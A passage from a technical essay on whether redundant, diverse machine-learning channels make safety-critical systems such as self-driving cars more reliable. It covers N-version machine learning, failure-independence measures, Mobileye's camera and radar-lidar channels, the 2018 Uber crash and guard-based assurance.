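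A system that can stop safely when its networks disagree is in danger on 12 of these inputs. A system that must always act on an answer has no correct answer to act on for any of the 20.

### N-version machine learning

Machida proposed N-version machine learning, which applies N-version programming to trained models. The system obtains several predictions for the same task and compares or combines them. According to Machida (2025), this method protects against prediction errors rather than software faults, costs less than N-version programming, and gets its diversity from algorithms, training settings and input data.

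Machida defines diversity by behaviour. Let E₁ and E₂ be the sets of inputs on which two models fail. The *intersection of errors* is

α = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / min(|E₁|, |E₂|)

where the vertical bars mean the number of inputs in a set. A smaller α means more *model diversity*. For A and B it is 20/40 = 0.5. The formula contains nothing about who built the models or from what.

The proposal also covers *input diversity*, Machida's name for what Ashmore and colleagues call data diversity. The system gives one model two views of the same scene, such as images from two cameras at slightly different angles. Machida measures input diversity with β, the probability that the model fails on the second view given that it failed on the first.

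These numbers are the failure rates of three arrangements, where a failure means that both predictions are wrong. Let f₁ be the lower of the two models' failure rates and f₂ the higher.

- Two models with one view both fail with probability αf₁.
- One model with two views fails on both with probability βf₁.
- Two models with one view each both fail with probability f₁ × [βα + (1−β)(f₂ − αf₁)/(1−f₁)].

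In the last formula, the first term in the brackets covers second views on which model 1 would also fail, and the other term covers the rest. In Machida's example, each model fails on 20% of inputs. With β = 0.4 and α = 0.5, the three arrangements fail on 10%, 8% and 5.5% of inputs, while independent failures would give 4%. If α is below 0.2, giving both models the same view is better than giving them different views, because models that rarely fail on the same image may still fail on different images of the same scene.

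Machida tested six such arrangements, using two networks that classify handwritten digits and two versions of each image, one with added noise. The system answered only when the two predictions agreed. The failure rate ranged from 0.33% to 0.84%, a factor of 2.5, depending on how the same networks and images were combined.

The theoretical formula for this setting counts every joint failure as a system failure, although the rule would catch joint failures where the answers differ. The formula gives a reliability of 0.980 for A and B, but a system that answers only when A and B agree would avoid a wrong output on 988 of the 1,000 inputs. The formula therefore gives a conservative estimate for systems that can withhold an answer.

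### Coverage and certainty

For more than two models, Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, uses a pair of measures. *Coverage of errors* is the share of test inputs that at least one model gets right, and *certainty of accurate prediction* is the share that all of them get right. With S as the set of test inputs,

Cov = 1 − |E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ … ∩ E_N| / |S|

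Cer = 1 − |E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ E_N| / |S|

For A and B, coverage is 1 − 20/1,000 = 0.98 and certainty is 1 − 70/1,000 = 0.93. Adding a model can never reduce coverage or increase certainty.

Coverage does not separate diversity from accuracy. If B is replaced with a network that fails on only 20 inputs, all of which A also gets wrong, coverage is still 0.98, but A adds nothing because it fails on every input the new network fails on. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) addresses this problem for majority voting with *redundancy effectiveness*, the fraction of the gain expected under independence that a system achieves. The same idea works for pairs. Adding A to the original B reduces the number of inputs that every network gets wrong from 40 to 20, while independence predicts a reduction to 2, so the pair achieves 20/38, or 53%, of the expected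 gain. The pair with the replacement network achieves none of it.

Good coverage may also not help the system. Machida trained three very different algorithms on the same 60,000 handwritten digits: a convolutional neural network (a type common in image recognition), a random forest and a support vector machine. On 10,000 test digits, the neural network alone was right 98.91% of the time. At least one of the three was right on 99.34% of the digits, but a majority vote scored only 98.07%. If the three had failed independently, the vote would have scored 99.85%.

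The published counts show why the vote did harm. On 20 digits only the neural network was wrong, so the vote corrected it. On 104 others it was right, but both of the weaker models were wrong. Machida derives the general condition that a vote among three beats the best model only if the best model is wrong alone more often than the other two are wrong together without it. By the same count, three neural networks with different architectures would fail as a vote on 90 digits, compared with 89 for the best of them alone. (These counts treat any two wrong answers as a failed vote, so a system that stops when all three answers differ would do somewhat better.)

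Machida therefore recommends using different models mainly to detect errors, since any disagreement proves that at least one prediction is wrong. But disagreement can grow without any gain in coverage. In an experiment with Belgian traffic signs, one network received each image in four versions: original, shifted, rotated and with added noise. It misread three of the 45 stop signs in every version, so the altered images corrected no errors. All four predictions were correct for only 13 stop signs. This system would look highly diverse by the definition in *DSpot*, but the extra predictions produced many false alarms. A simpler neural network was a much better partner for the first because it read all 45 stop signs correctly, even though it made nearly twice as many errors over all types of sign.

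### Object detection

An object detector must find every pedestrian, car and bicycle in an image, so it can be partly right. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, give the example of an image with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. If any error makes the whole image count as wrong, coverage and certainty are both zero. If each object is counted separately, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3.

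For an image x, let O(x) be all the objects in question, both real ones and false detections. Let Eᵢ(x) be the objects that detector i misses or wrongly reports. The new measures are

Cov_OD = 1 − average over images of |E₁(x) ∩ … ∩ E_N(x)| / |O(x)|

Cer_OD = 1 − average over images of |E₁(x) ∪ … ∪ E_N(x)| / |O(x)|

An image with none of the objects in question counts as error-free. Within an image, all objects have equal weight, so a distant parked car matters as much as a pedestrian directly ahead.

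Nagao and Machida present certainty as the lowest reliability that any voting rule could give and coverage as the highest. For classifiers, coverage is an upper limit only if the system must answer. A and B have a coverage of 98%, but the comparator avoids a wrong output on 98.8% of inputs because it can withhold an answer.

They tested seven detectors on images from a driving simulator, in all 21 pairs and all 35 groups of three. They conclude that detectors with different architectures cover each other's errors better than detectors from the same family do. The best pair, FCOS with SSD, had a coverage of 0.929, while pairs from the YOLO family had between 0.845 and 0.855. But the worst pair, SSD with one of the YOLO detectors, also combined different architectures, and its coverage was 0.842. This is good evidence for the behavioural view, because a list of architectures would not have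 shown which pair to choose.

Their advice on choosing a third detector is less convincing. They recommend the candidate with the lowest certainty when paired with each of the existing two, and adding RT-DETR to FCOS and SSD on this principle gave the highest coverage, 0.947. However, YOLOv5n had lower certainty than YOLOv11n with both FCOS and SSD, yet adding it gave slightly less coverage (0.937 compared with 0.941). Low certainty may mean that a detector makes different errors from the others, or only that it makes more errors.

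Higher coverage did not guarantee better output either. When Nagao and Machida increased the number of camera views from one to five, all processed by the same detector, coverage rose from 0.81 to 0.90. But the usual accuracy score for detectors fell from 0.52 to 0.39 under the most generous voting rule, and further under the others. The five sets of detections together contained more correct information, but none of the voting rules could separate it from the errors.

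### Redundant networks and functional safety

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) argue in *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems* that deep learning conflicts with existing functional safety standards because it is partly random and depends on training data. They give examples of how redundant and diverse networks can help reconcile the two. In Morikawa and Matsubara's reading, the standards do not allow a design with an explicit probability of violating a safety requirement, but a network can give wrong outputs even if its developers followed every step correctly.

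In a follow-up, *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues (2024) build a chain of specialised networks. A *meta-classifier*, itself a trained network, estimates how likely the first network is to classify an image correctly. If the estimate is too low, it passes the image to a second network, trained on images that the first stage rejected. A third stage works in the same way. If all three stages reject the image, the system gives no classification and triggers a safety measure, such as slowing the car.

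On 12,630 images of German road signs, the first network alone was wrong on 37.5%. The chain gave wrong answers on 7.9%, right answers on 64.1% and no answer on 28.0%. When Aldomà and colleagues made the chain answer every time, it was wrong on 32.7%, so most of the improvement came from the option to decline. Declining also lost some right answers, since the first network would have correctly classified 937 of the 3,533 images left unanswered. The networks were small and made far too many errors for a real vehicle, and the results do not show how much a chain of accurate networks would gain. Only one network classifies each image, so the networks are not redundant channels in the sense used here, and a meta-classifier that is wrongly confident lets an error through unchecked.

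Systems that compare redundant outputs need a rule for when two answers are the same. Conventional redundant computers should produce results that match bit for bit. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* argues that this test does not suit functions such as camera-based object detection, where correct outputs can vary, and that engineers must compare meanings instead. For example, two detectors may draw slightly different boxes around the same pedestrian. Nagao and Machida treat two boxes as a match if their overlap is at least half of their combined area. A looser rule would turn some of the alarms in the example of A and B into accepted errors, and a stricter one would make the comparator reject some correct answers.

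Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Safexplain* software runs AI models redundantly and with diversity to protect against both random hardware faults and wrong predictions. These two purposes need separate evidence.

### AI models as voting nodes

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, take their solution from distributed computing. A *Byzantine* fault is one in which a computer may do anything at all, including sending different messages to different partners. A network of computers can still agree on one result despite f such faults if it has at least 3f + 1 members and 2f + 1 of them must agree. deVadoss and Artzt propose to treat AI models as the members. Four models could tolerate one faulty model, with three needed for a decision. They recommend that the models differ in algorithm, architecture, hardware and training data, and ideally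 come from different vendors.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if no more than f models are faulty, and the size of the group does not ensure this. If A and B were two of the four models, they would together exceed the limit on 2% of inputs, however good the other two were. With two models right and two wrong, neither side reaches three votes and the system makes no decision, which is acceptable only if it has a safe fallback. If a third model makes the same error as A and B, the wrong answer passes the vote. deVadoss and Artzt concede that a single flaw affecting more than f models voids the guarantee, and that models with a common bias could "consistently agree on a bad decision".

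In one of deVadoss and Artzt's own examples, four of a car's five modules judge an object on the road to be a harmless plastic bag, while the fifth takes it for a person and votes to brake. The car follows the majority and drives on. The four are right in this case, but the vote would be the same if they shared a blind spot and only the fifth module saw a real pedestrian. deVadoss and Artzt also suggest restarting or replacing a module that often deviates from the consensus. With learned models, this could remove the module whose errors differ most from the others', leaving a group that agrees more often without being right more often.

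A deviating output is also a poor sign that a learned module is broken, because a trained model that is working properly can still be wrong about a particular image. The set of "faulty" members therefore changes from one input to the next.

### The price of forcing models apart

Developers could try to produce behavioural diversity directly, for example by adding a penalty for shared errors to the training objective or by giving each network different data. Both methods may make the individual networks worse. Machida notes that developers in practice use all the available data to make the best single model, so dividing the data leaves each network with fewer examples. Nagao and Machida show a similar effect with different camera views. When the detector used a camera 60 centimetres to one side, its accuracy score on the objects visible to the central camera fell from 0.52 to between 0.21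 and 0.24.

A low correlation can hide such a loss. Suppose a developer makes A and B more different until each fails on 200 of the 1,000 inputs and both fail on 50. The correlation falls from 0.42 to (0.05 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.06, which is close to independence. But joint failures rise from 20 to 50, and the comparator raises at least 300 alarms instead of 58. A safety case that gave only the correlation would make this look like an improvement. Reporting the number of joint failures, the number with identical wrong answers and each network's failure rate would show that the system had become worse.

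### Inputs outside the test

All these measures describe a set of test inputs, but a safety case concerns the inputs that the system will receive in operation. Sampling error accounts for part of the gap. If the 1,000 inputs are a random sample of real conditions, 20 joint failures are compatible with a true rate between about 1.2% and 3.1%. Estimates from small samples are much less precise. In Machida's test, at least one of three neural networks read each of the 45 stop signs correctly, but with so few images the true rate of joint failure could still be about 6%.

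More test images from the same source would reduce that uncertainty, but would not show what happens in conditions missing from the source, such as fog or snow. *DSpot* expands a program's existing tests to expose differences between versions, and a developer could likewise search for new images on which two networks disagree. This search takes little effort because it doesn't require correct answers for the images. However, it cannot find images on which both networks give the same wrong answer, and a comparator misses these failures too.

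Evidence about ingredients is therefore useful even if diversity is defined by behaviour. If only one of two networks was trained on snowy roads, an engineer has reason to expect them to behave differently in snow before testing either one there. That expectation may be wrong, as the unpredictable results for SSD show, but a measurement made on clear roads gives no reason to expect a difference in snow.

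## The view that different sensors make learned channels independent

Networks trained on different roads may still fail on the same roads, and engineers can find out only by testing them. Engineers have a firmer reason to expect different failures from different sensors, because the sensors work on different physical principles. A camera records light, radar measures the echoes of radio waves, and lidar times the return of laser pulses. Low sun can blind a camera but has no effect on radio waves. On this view, channels that use different sensors will fail almost independently, even if one company trained all their networks.

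Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies carmakers with driver-assistance chips and software, has developed this view into a product design and a mathematical argument.

### True Redundancy

Many self-driving cars combine camera, radar and lidar signals into one model of their surroundings, a process known as sensor fusion. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) objects that such sensors complement each other but do not back each other up, because the car needs all of them to build its one model. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, gives two examples of what can go wrong: mud on the front camera, and large metal plates on the road that confuse the radar. (Weast worked for Intel, then Mobileye's owner, and was Mobileye's vice president for standards.)

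Mobileye calls its alternative True Redundancy. One channel uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each channel must sense every element of the environment and build a full model of it. To check that each channel could drive alone, Mobileye ran two fleets of test cars, one without radar or lidar and one without cameras. The finished car relies mainly on the camera channel and uses the radar-lidar channel as a backup.

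Mobileye describes the benefit as a multiplication, in which the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the probabilities for the two channels. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. (Both would also stop working if their owner fell into a swimming pool.)

Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities would also greatly reduce the testing needed. Mobileye estimates that validating each software update takes hundreds of millions of hours of data for a car with a single fused model, but only tens of thousands for one with separate channels.

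### How much dependence the argument allows

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for one safety-critical sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Testing for that directly would require recording 3.3 million cars for a year, so they propose building three channels on different technologies and having them vote on whether the current situation is dangerous. They do not assume that the channels are completely independent. The vote can result in a *miss*, where a dangerous situation is classified as safe, or a *ghost*, where a safe situation is classified as dangerous. A ghost at high speed can make the car brake hard for no reason, and it may then be hit from behind.

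They call two failures *one-side c-approximate independent* if

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

If c = 1, the channels fail together no more often than independent channels would. A larger c allows more joint failures. The condition sets only an upper limit on joint failures because a designer has no reason to object to fewer.

The vote misses when any two of the three channels miss together. If each channel misses with probability at most p, the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound holds for ghosts, so the probability of either kind of mistake is at most 6cp².

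Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that each channel needs testing on the order of 10⁵ hours of data instead of 10⁹. With p = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 6c × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target only if c is no more than about 1.7. For two channels with equal failure rates, c and the failure correlation ρ are related by

c = 1 + ρ(1−p)/p

so a c of 1.7 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.000007. The earlier example with p = 10⁻⁴ and ρ = 0.01 gives a c of about 101.

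The argument could still hold with a c of 101 if the channels were better. How much better they would need to be depends on whether c or ρ stays constant as they improve.

| Dependence between channels | Failure rate each channel needs for the target |
|---|---|
| c = 1 | 1 in 77,000 hours |
| c = 1.7 | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| c stays at 101 | 1 in 780,000 hours |
| ρ stays at 0.01 | 1 in 60 million hours |

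With a constant ρ of 0.01, a second channel reduces failures by a factor of at most about 100, which is roughly the gain van der Meulen found for reliable programs. If sensors behave the same way, most of the saving in test data disappears.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect c to be small for physical reasons. Radar works well in bad weather but can err because of irrelevant metal objects, which do not trouble a camera. Fog, heavy rain and snow impair both camera and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects, while the lidar may report objects that are not there because its pulses bounce off particles in the air. Their definitions do not count these two different errors as a joint failure. They also argue that in heavy fog the impaired sensors would make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary stop would do little harm. These reasons are plausible, but none yields a value for c, and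 measuring one at such low failure rates would take far more driving than the method is meant to save.

### From 10,000 hours to 100 million

Weast multiplies the two channels' average times between failures. If the camera channel and the radar-lidar channel each go 10⁴ hours on average between failures that could cause a crash, Weast gets 10⁸ hours for the whole car, well above the goal of 10⁷. A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate 10⁴ hours for a channel within a few months. Weast calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but by Weast's own figure for humans, one injury accident in 50,000 hours, it would be 2,000 times safer.

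However, multiplying hours by hours gives square hours. To get a time, one must divide by the length of the interval within which two failures count as simultaneous. Weast's figure is correct if that interval is an hour. If each channel has a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing in any given hour, both fail in the same hour once in 10⁸ hours. But a camera failure at 2:05 and a radar failure at 2:50 fall in the same hour and still do no joint harm unless the camera failure lasts at least 45 minutes.

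Suppose each channel fails once every T hours on average, independently of the other, and each failure lasts d hours. Two failures overlap if one begins less than d hours before or after the other, so overlaps occur about once every T²/(2d) hours. With T = 10⁴:

| Each failure lasts | Average time between overlaps |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 180 billion hours |
| 1 minute | 3 billion hours |
| 1 hour | 50 million hours |
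| 1 day | 2 million hours |

Which row applies depends on how long the failure lasts. Mud may stay on a lens all day, while a missed pedestrian matters for a few seconds. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, who worked at Intel and Mobileye, found from recordings of German motorway traffic that a false alarm must last more than a second to have noticeable consequences (*MTBF Model for AVs*, 2022). Weast argues that only errors that could endanger somebody should count as failures, and questions whether a sensor that detects an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed.

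The figure for one-second failures is unrealistically good. It implies that a million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would suffer one overlap in 600 years. In practice, shared causes would produce joint failures long before chance did. If one in 100 of a channel's failures has a cause that also disables the other channel, joint failures occur every 100 × 10⁴ = 10⁶ hours, however long each failure lasts. To meet Weast's goal of 10⁷ hours, no more than one in 1,000 of a channel's failures can have such a cause.

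Oboril and colleagues estimate the collision rate by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability of a traffic situation in which an error causes a crash. This treats the errors and the situations as independent, though fog could make both more likely.

### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

A car with two channels also needs a rule for when they disagree. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond" / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, braking whenever any one of three sensors reports danger would triple the probability of unnecessary braking. A majority vote among three avoids this, but it works reliably only for decisions with two options. In Mobileye's example, three systems propose turning left, turning right and going straight. No proposal has a majority, and averaging left and right could steer the car into the obstacle that both were avoiding.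 Three systems will also hardly ever give exactly the same curve for the shape of a lane.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 presentation, offer a substitute for the vote. (Shalev-Schwartz is the slides' spelling of Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer.) Their Primary–Guardian–Fallback scheme, or PGF, has four steps:

1. The Primary proposes an answer, such as a path for the car.
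2. The Guardian judges whether that proposal is valid, without making one of its own.
3. If the Guardian accepts the proposal, the car follows it.
4. If the Guardian rejects it, the car follows a proposal that the Fallback has made separately.

The car can go wrong in three ways. The Guardian may accept a bad proposal from the Primary. It may rightly reject a bad proposal when the Fallback's is also bad. Or it may reject a good proposal when the Fallback's is bad. Each of these takes two errors. If each component errs with probability ε, independently of the others, the probability of a wrong result is

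ε² + ε²(1−ε) + ε²(1−ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³

which is the same as for a majority vote among three. Components that each err once in 1,000 decisions would together err about three times in a million. For a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, PGF is equivalent to a majority vote. If the camera is the Primary and the radar is the Guardian, the lidar decides whenever they disagree.

PGF solves the problem of choosing between proposals, but it depends on independence as much as a vote does. With c-approximate independence, the bound becomes 3cε². The Guardian is a guard as defined earlier, and the scheme allows it to be learned. A learned Guardian with the same blind spot as the Primary would approve the Primary's mistakes. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a similar proposal by Kopetz, with a primary system, a monitor, a fallback and a separate system that decides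 between them.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue that feeding all the sensors into one large network would waste whatever independence they have. They prove this for a simplified model in which the correct answer is either +1 or −1. Two signals, representing radar and lidar, give the answer directly but are wrong with probability ε. A third, representing the camera, is equally reliable, but the network must learn to decode it by multiplying three inputs. Networks trained separately and combined by a vote reach an error of order ε². A single network trained on all the signals learns the two easy ones first. It then makes so few errors that few of the training examples teach it to use the camera. Its error stays at about ε for roughly 1/ε times as long as it takes to learn the camera signal alone, which is 1,000 times as long if ε is one in 1,000. The model assumes that the signals' errors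 are independent, so the proof supports training the channels separately but gives no evidence that real sensors fail independently.

### What the channels may still share

Weather can make channels fail together even if neither influences the other, as in Eckhardt and Lee's coin example. Suppose fog covers 1% of driving time and makes the camera channel fail 50 times as often as in clear weather, and the radar-lidar channel 10 times as often. Suppose also that the channels fail independently within fog and within clear weather. Over all driving, the camera channel then fails 1.49 times as often as in clear weather, the radar-lidar channel 1.09 times as often, and both together 5.99 times as often. This gives c = 5.99/(1.49 × 1.09), or about 3.7, more than twice what the 2017 argument allows. If fog has no effect on the radar-lidar channel, c is exactly 1, however often the camera channel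 fails in fog. Sensor diversity therefore helps most when a condition that degrades one channel has no effect on the other, and fog has almost no effect on radar.

Channels with different sensors can still make the same mistakes because of how their training data was labelled. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe a system that labels recordings automatically. It can use later parts of the recording, an expensive lidar that covers all directions, and a base model trained on a large amount of unlabelled data. If a dark object reflects too little laser light for this lidar to detect, it may go unlabelled. A camera network trained on those labels could learn to ignore such objects even when they are plainly visible in the image, and the car's own lidar might miss them too. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also describe a large "teacher" network that trains smaller networks for Mobileye's products.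 If networks in both channels learned from one teacher, or from labels made by one base model, they could learn the same errors.

Both channels may also depend on the same map. Mobileye builds its maps from data collected by cameras in its customers' cars, and the 2017 design uses the maps to convert an object's place in a flat image into a position on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that when a stationary vehicle is 150 metres ahead, a position error of 5 metres, about 3%, can determine whether it appears to be at the roadside or in the car's own lane. If both channels use the same outdated map to assign objects to lanes, both could put that vehicle in the wrong place.

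Both channels also depend on the same driving rules. Mobileye passes each channel's model of the road separately through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and for the right response when a distance becomes unsafe. The formulas contain assumptions, for instance about how hard the car in front might brake or how fast a hidden pedestrian might move, and a wrong assumption affects both channels. Mobileye does not claim that redundancy solves this problem. For planning, which it treats separately from perception, it relies on a proof that a car following RSS will not cause an accident, provided its perception is correct and the assumptions hold.

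Some tasks have no second channel, such as reading the colour of a traffic light, which neither radar nor lidar can do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list a misread light among the errors a sensing system can make. MacSurfer carried a 2018 report on a red-light error by Mobileye's camera-only test car.

Rare objects may be the hardest case. A mattress on the road reflects light, radio waves and laser pulses, so every sensor may pick it up. The networks must still classify it as a hazard, and if none of them was trained on an example, they may all fail to do so. According to Weißenberg (2026), in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, neither cars with only cameras nor cars with many types of sensor reliably recognise unusual scenarios.

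### The 2018 Uber crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its lidar shortly afterwards. The software's classification of her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed hard braking for a second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The Board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road.

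Two sensors with different physical principles had both worked, but the software that handled both signals then made errors, and the difference between the sensors no longer helped. This is good evidence for Mobileye's objection to a single fused model, since a second channel with its own tracking software might have kept a record of Herzberg's path. It also shows the limits of separating channels by sensor. If the developers of two channels had assumed that people cross only at crosswalks, both channels could have made the same error.

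A week after the crash, Shashua (2018) wrote in *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts* that fusing the sensors "is good for comfort of driving but is bad for safety". Mobileye had played the police video of the crash on a television monitor and run its software on a recording of the screen. The software detected Herzberg and the bicycle about one second before the impact. A car at 40 miles per hour needs more than two seconds to stop, so the warning could have reduced the speed of the collision but not prevented it. Shashua attributed the software's low confidence to poor image quality. The test involved only a camera, so it could not show whether a radar-lidar channel would have succeeded in the same scene.

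### Mobileye's replies

The same test illustrates Mobileye's best answer to the problem of rare objects, which is to run several detection methods on the same sensor data. One method recognised familiar patterns in the video, another marked where the road was not free, and a third used the apparent motion of points in the image to find things that stood up from the road surface. Only pattern recognition depends on knowing what the object is, so the other two may detect a mattress that it misses. Mobileye calls this algorithmic redundancy and uses it within each channel. But all the methods in the camera channel depend on the same images, so they fail together if glare hides the object.

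Mobileye answers the objection that sensors share weaknesses by pointing to its imaging radar, which produces a far more detailed picture than ordinary car radar. In its annual report for 2025, the company says this radar has "almost fully independent failure modes" from the cameras. The physical argument for this independence is strong in fog and darkness, but weaker for errors involving labels, maps and rare objects, which do not depend on the type of signal.

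The two test fleets can show that each channel is able to drive alone, which it must do to count as a channel. Their logs can't be used to count joint failures, because a camera-only car and a radar-lidar car never meet the same scene at the same moment. Counting joint failures would require recordings from cars that carry both sets of sensors, and someone would have to check both channels against what was really there.

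Mobileye has also stopped basing its whole safety case on the time between failures. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) call a long time between failures critical but not sufficient, and add a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risks. This makes the safety case more complete, but the requirement for a long time between failures still relies on the multiplication.

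### Sensor arrangements in 2025 and 2026

Mobileye's description of its design has changed little. The annual report for 2025 describes True Redundancy as the fusion of "independent world-views" from a camera subsystem and a radar-lidar subsystem. It also says that PGF "only fails if two subsystems fail concurrently" and brings a "quadratic improvement". If the improvement is quadratic, halving each channel's failure rate p reduces joint failures to a quarter, but with a constant ρ of 0.01 and an initial p of 10⁻⁴, it would only halve them.

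The report applies the design to two products that Mobileye had not yet brought into commercial service. Chauffeur is for private cars whose drivers may look away from the road, and Drive is for vehicles without a driver. Chauffeur combines cameras and imaging radars on all sides with a lidar at the front. One circuit board, with two chips, handles the cameras and the map. A second board, with one chip, handles the radar and lidar and fuses the two channels. The boards protect against a broken chip, but all three chips are the same type, so a design fault could affect both channels.

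Popa (2026) reports in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that Mobileye will also operate driverless taxis itself. TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* gives the planned fleet size as about 100 vehicles at first and 17,000 within five years. More than 100 Volkswagen vans with Mobileye Drive were already taking part in pilot programmes. Mobileye (2026) announced that the certification body TÜV SÜD had recommended its safety management system after a year-long review. The review covered processes, policies and the division of responsibilities, not how often two channels fail together.

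Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo and most other developers combine several types of sensor. In 2024 Mobileye described Waymo's system as centred on lidar and built from several components, and Tesla's as a single network that turns images into driving decisions. These are a competitor's descriptions, but the difference in sensors is undisputed. Waymo's chief executive says that cameras alone cannot support fully autonomous driving (TechRadar, *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems*). A camera-only car can still have redundancy, because several cameras may cover the same area and several networks may process their images, but it has no sensor channel based on another physical principle to fall back on when darkness or glare affects all the cameras at once.

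Waymo's robotaxis carry a wide range of sensors, but some have still entered construction zones. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Waymo took its robotaxis off freeways in June 2026 for this reason. These incidents are weak evidence about the sensors themselves, since a car can detect every traffic cone and still drive into the zone if its map or planning software is wrong.

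## The view that safety should rest on a conventionally engineered guard

More sensors and networks give a car more learned channels, but somebody must still show how often those channels fail together. One way to avoid that task is to let the learned channels drive and base the proof of safety on a guard that engineers design, analyse and test by conventional methods. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024; revised June 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. Robin Bloomfield also took part in the TIGARS project, and John Rushby works at the research institute SRI International.

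### Why testing needs understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a safety case may rely only on components that people understand almost completely. People must know what a component does, how and why it does it, in what surroundings, and whether the finished product matches its design. Bloomfield and Rushby require this because testing alone cannot show that a system meets the required failure rates. If all that is known about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. An aircraft function that may fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours would therefore need about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

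Engineers need less testing to support a safety claim when they understand the design. Suppose they have examined it and are 95% confident that it contains no faults. A run of n hours without failure then supports a prediction of about 10n more hours without failure. A new system has few copies in service in its first year, so it may need to be safe for only 100,000 hours in total. Testing for 10,000 hours can support that, and each year of safe operation then provides evidence for the next.

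Nobody can inspect the millions of weights in a trained network and conclude that they contain no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, add that mathematical verification works for small networks but not for those of the size a car needs, which also lack a formal specification to verify them against. They call reliance on a conventionally engineered guard the dependability perspective. Under the opposite view, the trustworthiness perspective, assurance comes from careful training, testing and analysis of the network itself. They see merit in both and describe a spectrum between them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, summarize the dependability perspective, which they favour, as "safe use of AI" in place of "safe AI". Engineers took the same approach years ago to purchased software whose origins they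 could not check.

### Two multiplications

Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply two channels' failure rates of 10⁻⁴ into a joint rate of 10⁻⁸. The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. Nobody can confirm this without about as much testing as it would take to confirm the 10⁻⁸ rate directly, and there is no strong reason to expect it. Some scenes are hard for any perception system. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which then dragged them several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such a case, and developers keep finding new ones however many they collect.

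Proponents of this view have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than those with a single component. They think engineers can gain modest confidence that components are independent and detect signs that they are not. But they object that nobody can show how much diversity helps in a particular system.

A guard that may be entirely free of faults supports a different multiplication. Let p be the probability that the primary channel fails on a demand, and let q be the probability that the guard contains any fault at all. If the guard has no faults, the two never fail together. If it has some, the worst possibility is that it fails every time the primary does. Therefore

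P(both fail) ≤ p × q

provided that the primary's failure rate does not depend on whether the guard has a fault. With p = 10⁻⁴ and q = 0.05, the bound is 5 × 10⁻⁶. With q = 0.001 it is 10⁻⁷. The failure correlation ρ does not appear, because the bound already assumes the worst case.

Bloomfield and Rushby call such guards "possibly perfect". The argument needs a guard simple enough that someone could believe it has no faults, including hazards missing from its specification. A perception network always has some error rate, so the probability q that a learned guard has a fault is 1, and the bound is just p, which is no better than the primary alone.

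### The ladder

Bloomfield and Rushby take their model from nuclear power, where plants usually have three layers of protection. A control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, a limitation system brings it back while it keeps running. If the plant still exceeds its safety limits, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's safety target. Emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and the limitation system, as a diverse second layer, almost certainly makes them rarer.

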